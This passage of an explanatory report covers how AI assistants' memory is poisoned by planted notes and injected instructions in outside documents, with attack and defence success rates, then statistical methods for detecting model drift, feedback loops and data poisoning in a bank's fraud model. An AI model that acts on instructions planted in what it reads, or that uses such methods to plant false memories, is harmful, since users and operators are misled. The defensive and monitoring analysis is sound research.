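Even so, over sequences of up to 60 tasks from several fields, the share of tasks affected fell in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15 percent, probably because Letta keeps some core notes permanently in the context. But when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, Letta showed no later effect, and the other systems acted on the instruction in only 2 to 5 percent of later tasks.

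A single false note is less likely to be loaded as the number of relevant notes in memory grows. Suppose a system loads five notes at random from those relevant to a question. A false note has a 50 percent chance of being loaded if there are ten relevant notes, but a 5 percent chance if there are 100. Copying can offset this. If one in ten new notes repeats the falsehood, its share of the memory stays at a tenth, however large the memory grows.

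People outside the laboratory have tried to manipulate assistants' memory for profit. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers, who call this AI recommendation poisoning. The report is better evidence that companies or criminals see an opportunity than that they have changed the answers many people get.

### Defences

Blocking known propaganda sites is simple but may achieve little. After GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for one of 34 answers, down from 30, but about as many answers as before agreed with the claim (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is small, but a claim can also reach the model through other sites. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos warns that propagandists place false material on sites that look trustworthy. Clear attribution helps even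 when there is no better source, because it shows readers that a claim comes only from the Russian defence ministry.

Developers can instruct a model not to save anything to memory merely because of an instruction in an outside document. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to optimise such instructions, and the optimised versions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false notes about preferences or beliefs from 95 to 6 percent. When they adapted the attack to the defence, the rate rose to 65 percent. Marking outside text as untrusted kept the rate below 5 percent for GPT-5.5, but the rate was still 70 percent for GPT-5.4. A defence that works with one version of a model may fail with another, so developers need to test it again after every update.

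Checking each note before saving it can miss harm that depends on other notes or on the situation. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. Without defences, 55 to 67 percent of the answers matched the attacker's aim. Filters stopped many notes that were harmful on their own, but were much less effective against notes that became harmful only in combination or in a particular situation. A stricter filter would also reject useful notes, because the text of these harmful notes contains nothing wrong when read alone.

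Developers can add a second check when the system loads notes, when the combination of notes and the task are known. They can also record where each note came from, which makes copies easier to find, and ask users to confirm notes that would affect payments or private data. For agents, access limits enforced outside the model are more dependable than instructions, since an agent cannot search a mailbox it cannot open. However, someone then has to grant access whenever a task needs it.

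### Gradual accumulation and delayed effects

In-context feedback loops are the clearest case of gradual change, because each round builds on the one before. But they normally restart with each new session, so they cannot cause a decline over months unless the agent saves its results. Authorisation drift recurs at a steady rate. A planted page often takes effect all at once, when it first ranks high enough for the assistant to read it, even if its publisher spent months adding pages.

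A false memory is usually planted once and affects answers later, but across many users the effect can look gradual. Suppose a popular web page plants the same false note in 1,000 people's assistants on one day, and each person has a 2 percent chance per day of asking a related question. If the note biases every related answer, about 20 people get a biased answer on the first day and about 450 within a month. The operator would see a slow rise in affected users, even though all the notes were planted on the first day.

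Notes that are harmful only in combination can build up over several sessions without any effect, then suddenly change the answers when the last one arrives. A single false note could have a growing effect mainly by being copied, but in most of the systems that Yang and colleagues tested, new notes crowded out the false ones faster than the copies spread.

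## Detecting a change and finding its cause

Operators usually see a model's inputs and scores immediately, but learn about its mistakes weeks or months later. They can detect a change in the data from the inputs alone. Under certain assumptions, they can also use the scores to estimate how much worse the model is performing, but they need the outcomes to confirm that estimate. Finding the cause often takes an experiment as well.

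### Tests on the inputs

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. For a single number, such as the amount of a payment, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_z \big|F_0(z) - F_t(z)\big|$$

$F_0(z)$ is the share of old inputs that are no larger than $z$, and $F_t(z)$ is the same share for new inputs. With 1,000 inputs from each period, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points between the two shares at any $z$ is significant at the 5 percent level. Most inputs have many features, and testing 32 independent features at that level would give an 81 percent chance of at least one false alarm if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction limits that chance to at most 5 percent by dividing the 5 percent level by the number of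 tests.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of condensing images before testing them for a shift. They altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing most of one class. The best method overall was to test the class probabilities that the deployed classifier already produces. It detected 47 percent of the shifts with 100 new images and 79 percent with 10,000, compared with 36 and 72 percent for tests on the raw pixels. Only 54 percent of small shifts were detected, even with 10,000 images.

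Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. The standard division of the digits into training and test images is supposed to be random, but the tests found a difference. The sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training images. In another dataset, the old pictures showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect any difference, however small. With a million inputs from each period, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is significant. Many banks therefore measure the size of a shift with the population stability index, which compares the old share $p_i$ and the new share $q_i$ of each category:

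$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a population stability index above 0.2 is typically treated as a significant shift. If online payments rise from 20 to 45 percent of the total, the index is 0.30, but the model's overall error rate doesn't change if it misjudges 3 percent of both online and shop payments. The index is zero when only the right answers change, as in the newsletter example.

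Recent studies confirm that input shift is a poor guide to lost accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports large input shifts at two outside sites, but only one of the shifts substantially reduced accuracy in recognising tumours. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) also found harmless shifts in data on incomes and hospital readmissions. Operators still rely heavily on tests for input shift. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found monitoring of changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes in only two sources.

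*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports large input shifts at two outside sites, but a substantial loss of accuracy in recognising tumours at only one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) also found harmless shifts in data on incomes and hospital readmissions. Even so, operators rely heavily on tests for input shifts. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found only two sources on monitoring changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

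Operators can still use input tests to choose which cases to check. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then compared the model's answers with the true labels for the inputs this classifier most confidently identified as new. If the model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This takes far fewer labels than checking every input, but the most unusual inputs may be harder than typical new ones.

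### Accuracy estimates without labels

Operators can also estimate a calibrated model's accuracy from its scores. If it gives 1,000 flagged payments an average fraud probability of 80 percent, about 800 should be fraudulent, a precision of about 80 percent. Solozobov points out that this method becomes unreliable when operators need it most. If honest customers start to make payments like the flagged ones, precision may fall to 60 percent while the average score, and therefore the estimate, stays at 80 percent.

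Other methods replace calibration with a different assumption or add one to it:

| Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Average the model's confidence | Its probabilities are still calibrated |
| Reweight old labelled cases | The relation of outcome to input is constant, and the old data cover the new inputs |
| Estimate the new outcome frequencies | The inputs typical of each outcome are constant |
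| Count cases below a confidence threshold | Their share still matches the error rate |
| Allow inputs and outcomes to shift together | Only a few features have shifted along with the outcomes |

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduces the last method. An operator can run several methods on the same data. If their estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong. Even estimates that agree may all be wrong, because none of the methods can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

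Solozobov's experiment illustrates this limit. It tested a combination of several indicators that need no labels on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial shifts. The combination detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift, but missed every concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

### Sequential tests on delayed labels

Once outcomes arrive, an operator can measure the error rate directly, but testing it frequently for changes produces false alarms even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests account for the repetition. Their designers choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, then try to detect real changes as quickly as possible within that limit.

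Suppose an operator labels 100 random cases a week and the normal error rate is 5 percent. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when the errors in one week reach a fixed number. A CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum) instead keeps a running total $S_t$ of the errors above some reference level, here 7 a week:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + e_t - 7\big)$$

Here $e_t$ is the number of errors in week $t$. The total stays near zero in normal weeks and climbs when errors are persistently high. The table gives the average number of weeks until an alarm:

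| Rule for an alarm | No change (false alarm) | Error rate rises to 10% | Error rate rises to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 errors in a week | 35 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| At least 12 errors in a week | 234 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| CUSUM total of at least 6 | about 230 | 2.6 | 5.6 |

Raising the weekly limit from 10 to 12 makes false alarms much rarer but nearly triples the time needed to detect the smaller rise. CUSUM has about as few false alarms as the stricter weekly rule and detects the smaller rise in little more than half the time, because it adds up evidence from earlier weeks. These figures exclude the wait for labels, so if customers take two months to report fraud, every alarm comes two months later.

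The calculation assumes that the weeks are independent. Real data often violate this assumption, for example because the same customers return. Darabi and colleagues used a CUSUM test whose false-alarm guarantee depends on similar assumptions. In their simulations, the test met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases, and in 128 after they adjusted the threshold for extreme values.

An operator may also want to know how high the current error rate could be. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) label a random sample of recent cases and calculate an upper limit on the error rate that remains valid however often the operator checks it. If the limit exceeds a tolerated level, the system stops answering on its own and hands cases to people. When labels are scarce, the limit can be far above the error rate in the sample. If 4 percent of 200 labelled cases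 are wrong, a standard formula for a single check gives a limit of about 13 percent, and the limit must be higher to allow for repeated checks. With 2,000 labels and the same share of errors, the single-check limit is about 7 percent.

### Changed people or faulty data

An alarm does not show whether people have changed or the software that records their data has failed. Leest and colleagues try to tell the two apart with counterfactual model testing. They take old cases with known outcomes and add the faults recorded in today's system logs, such as missing ages or outdated activity figures. They also reweight the cases to match today's population, using only data that the faults have not affected. They then estimate the model's current performance from its performance on the altered cases.

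The same set-up can show which fault is most worth repairing. If $G$ is the current population and $M$ the current state of the data processing, the gain from repairing fault $j$ is

$$\tau_j = V(G,\ M \text{ with } j \text{ repaired}) - V(G,\ M)$$

where $V$ is the model's performance. Across 12 datasets with missing values, assuming no change gave an average error of 0.048 in the estimated F1 score. Reweighting alone reduced this to 0.040, and the full method to 0.026. The method was not always better. For loan defaults with missing values, its average error was 0.034, compared with 0.029 for assuming no change.

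Leest and colleagues also added five faults to 12 weeks of real data and followed a model that predicts cancellations of a music service over that period. In week 6, user profiles were missing for a substantial share of cases, but restoring them would have improved the model little. Correcting a wrong list of payment types would have helped more. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp drop in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for unknown reasons. Because the researchers created the faults and gave the method information about most of them as input, these results don't show how well engineers could apply the method to real failures.

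### Who is affected, and why

If outcomes are available from both periods, an operator can split a rise in the average loss into two parts:

$$R_t - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_x \big(P_t(x)-P_0(x)\big)\,L_0(x)}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_x P_t(x)\,\big(L_t(x)-L_0(x)\big)}_{\text{concept shift}}$$

A model's average error can rise because the mix of cases changes (covariate shift) or because the model makes more errors on the same kinds of cases (concept shift). Suppose a model misjudges 10 percent of online payments and 2 percent of shop payments, and online payments rise from 20 to 40 percent of the total. That alone raises the overall error rate from 3.6 to 5.2 percent. If the error rate on online payments also rises to 12 percent, the overall rate reaches 6 percent. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the increase and concept shift for 0.8.

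*Who experiences large model decay and why?* applies this split to subgroups. Its method, called SHIFT, first tests whether either kind of shift has caused a large drop in performance in any sizeable subgroup. If so, it tests whether changes in a few variables could explain the drop. Users set the minimum subgroup size and performance drop in advance, which reduces alarms about trivial changes.

The paper's two real examples compare places rather than dates. In the first, the researchers trained a model on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance, and its accuracy was 13.7 percent lower in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half the people there, for whom accuracy was 19.4 percent lower, and demographic variables could explain the losses. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining it for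 everyone raised the overall AUC to 0.730, but the retrained model did worse than chance in one subgroup, with a very uncertain AUC of 0.418 (95 percent interval 0.246 to 0.592).

In the second example, a model that predicts hospital readmissions was 6.1 percent less accurate at a new hospital. The number of emergency visits stood out as an explanation for both kinds of shift, which suggested that its definition might have changed. The two hospitals did extract this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the difference, the loss from covariate shift was no longer significant. SHIFT can still miss real losses. In a simulation with thousands of cases, it detected a concept shift in one subgroup only 56 percent of the time.

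### Detecting the model's own influence

None of these methods can show whether the model caused the shift. Hardt's formula estimates the model's influence from three successive versions, but only if nothing else changes between them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tests for this influence. The experiment divides the inputs into groups, gives every case in a group the same prediction regardless of the truth, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If certain cases become more common whenever their group receives a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, because an outside trend would rarely follow the same schedule.

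On loan and water-quality data with simulated feedback, the test detected nearly every loop except the weakest. On card payments, it failed because only 0.17 percent were fraudulent. The false detection rate ranged from 0 to 20 percent across the experiments, even though the researchers set the significance level at 1 percent. A conventional detector of rising error rates found none of the loops, since feedback can make a model more accurate. The new test has little to detect once the model reaches a stable point, because the data stop changing.

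The test deliberately gives some people wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable for medical treatment. A milder alternative is to exempt a small random share of cases from the model's decisions. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems. Three groups said their systems' interventions hid the outcomes they needed to check the model. For instance, a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

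Suppose the bank flags 10,000 payments a month and lets a random 1 percent of them through. If 60 of those 100 prove fraudulent, the model's precision is about 60 percent, with a margin of error of 10 points. At an average loss of €100 per fraud, this costs the bank €6,000 a month. The bank can also retrain the model on these cases, giving each a weight of 100 so that together they represent all 10,000 flagged payments. But fraudsters adapt because the bank blocks the other 99 percent, so these cases do not show what would happen without the model. To find that out, the bank would have to use different models in separate markets and compare how fraud develops in each.

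### Signs of manipulation

Natural shifts usually involve many unconnected people. Manipulation is more likely if a few accounts or websites supply most of the unusual data, become active at the same time, and concentrate on a narrow subject. If 40 accounts, all opened in the same week, submit 300 of the 320 reports that one shop's payments are legitimate, that is good reason to investigate. But each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A faulty app update can make many honest customers complain at once, and chatbots cited the Pravda network mostly on narrow topics, partly because other sources were missing.

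Stronger evidence comes from how the suspected manipulators react to a change that only they would have reason to notice. If suspicious payments cluster just below the bank's €500 limit for extra checks, the bank could lower the limit to €400 at a random half of shops. A new cluster just below €400 at those shops alone would show that someone is adapting to the checks. To test for poisoning, the developers can retrain the model without the suspicious records and see whether the unwanted behaviour disappears. They should also retrain it with the suspicious records kept and an equal number of similar ordinary records removed, to make sure that the smaller dataset is not the reason. A clear result shows that the records caused the behaviour, but not that anyone intended it.

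### Diagnosing a fraud model

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. At launch, its model raises 10,000 alerts and 8,000 are correct, so its precision is 80 percent. Six months later, investigators check a random sample of alerts and find a precision of only 60 percent. The bank has already ruled out a data fault and stricter investigators. The table shows how five different causes could produce the same fall:

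| Cause | Alerts (correct ones) | Missed frauds | Launch version's precision today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud has become rarer (label shift) | 5,000 (3,000) | 800 | 60% |
| Fraudsters disguise their payments (evasion) | 5,000 (3,000) | 7,000 | About 60% |
| Honest customers' habits have changed (concept shift) | 13,300 (8,000) | 2,000 | 60% |
| Retraining on the model's own false alarms (feedback loop) | 13,300 (8,000) | 2,000 | 80% |
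| Retraining on false reports from fraudsters (poisoning) | 5,000 (3,000) | 7,000 | 80% |

The number of alerts separates the first two causes from the next two, but it cannot distinguish rarer fraud from better-disguised fraud. Nor can an estimate of the fraud rate based on the share of flagged payments, because it assumes label shift and would be about 0.4 percent in both cases. The bank needs to know how many frauds the model missed. If it investigates 10,000 random payments that raised no alert, it should find about 8 frauds if fraud has become rarer and about 70 if fraudsters have disguised it better. The bank could instead wait for customers' complaints, which will show the same difference later without the expense of an investigation.

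The bank should then run the launch version on today's payments. If its precision is still 80 percent, the updates have probably caused the problem. Evasion can occasionally produce the same result, because a disguise designed for the latest version may not work on an older one. An independent check of the labels used in retraining should identify the cause. In a feedback loop, the wrong labels are mostly on blocked payments that nobody verified. After poisoning, they come from customers or shops that reported fraud as legitimate, often with the signs of coordination described above.

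The right response depends on the cause. If fraud is rarer, the bank can recalibrate the scores and raise the alert threshold without retraining. If customers' habits have changed, retraining on recent, verified outcomes should help. It also helps against disguised fraud until the fraudsters adapt again. But after a feedback loop or poisoning, routine retraining adds more bad labels. The bank should return to an earlier version of the model and correct the labels before training a new one. If there are several causes, it may need to combine these responses.

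Real cases are rarely clear-cut. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that every fraud detector it tested got steadily worse over four successive periods. The paper attributes the decline to changes in the inputs, since it found no significant change in $P(y\mid x)$. But such a test can miss a small change if there are few confirmed frauds.

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that even where retraining suits the cause, it can make a model forget rare cases. Lamaakal and colleagues propose choosing the response based on the probable type of shift. In their tests, this was safer than retraining on a schedule. But their system recognises only covariate shift, concept shift, shift in a subgroup and no shift, so it has no category for a feedback loop or an attack.

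### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the act requires developers to limit feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Article 72 requires providers of all high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan, so it also covers a fixed model whose alerts change the data it receives. Solozobov objects that such rules assume access to outcomes that may not exist yet.

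From December 2027, these duties will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The act would therefore require a bank to monitor its credit-scoring model, but not the fraud model in this example.
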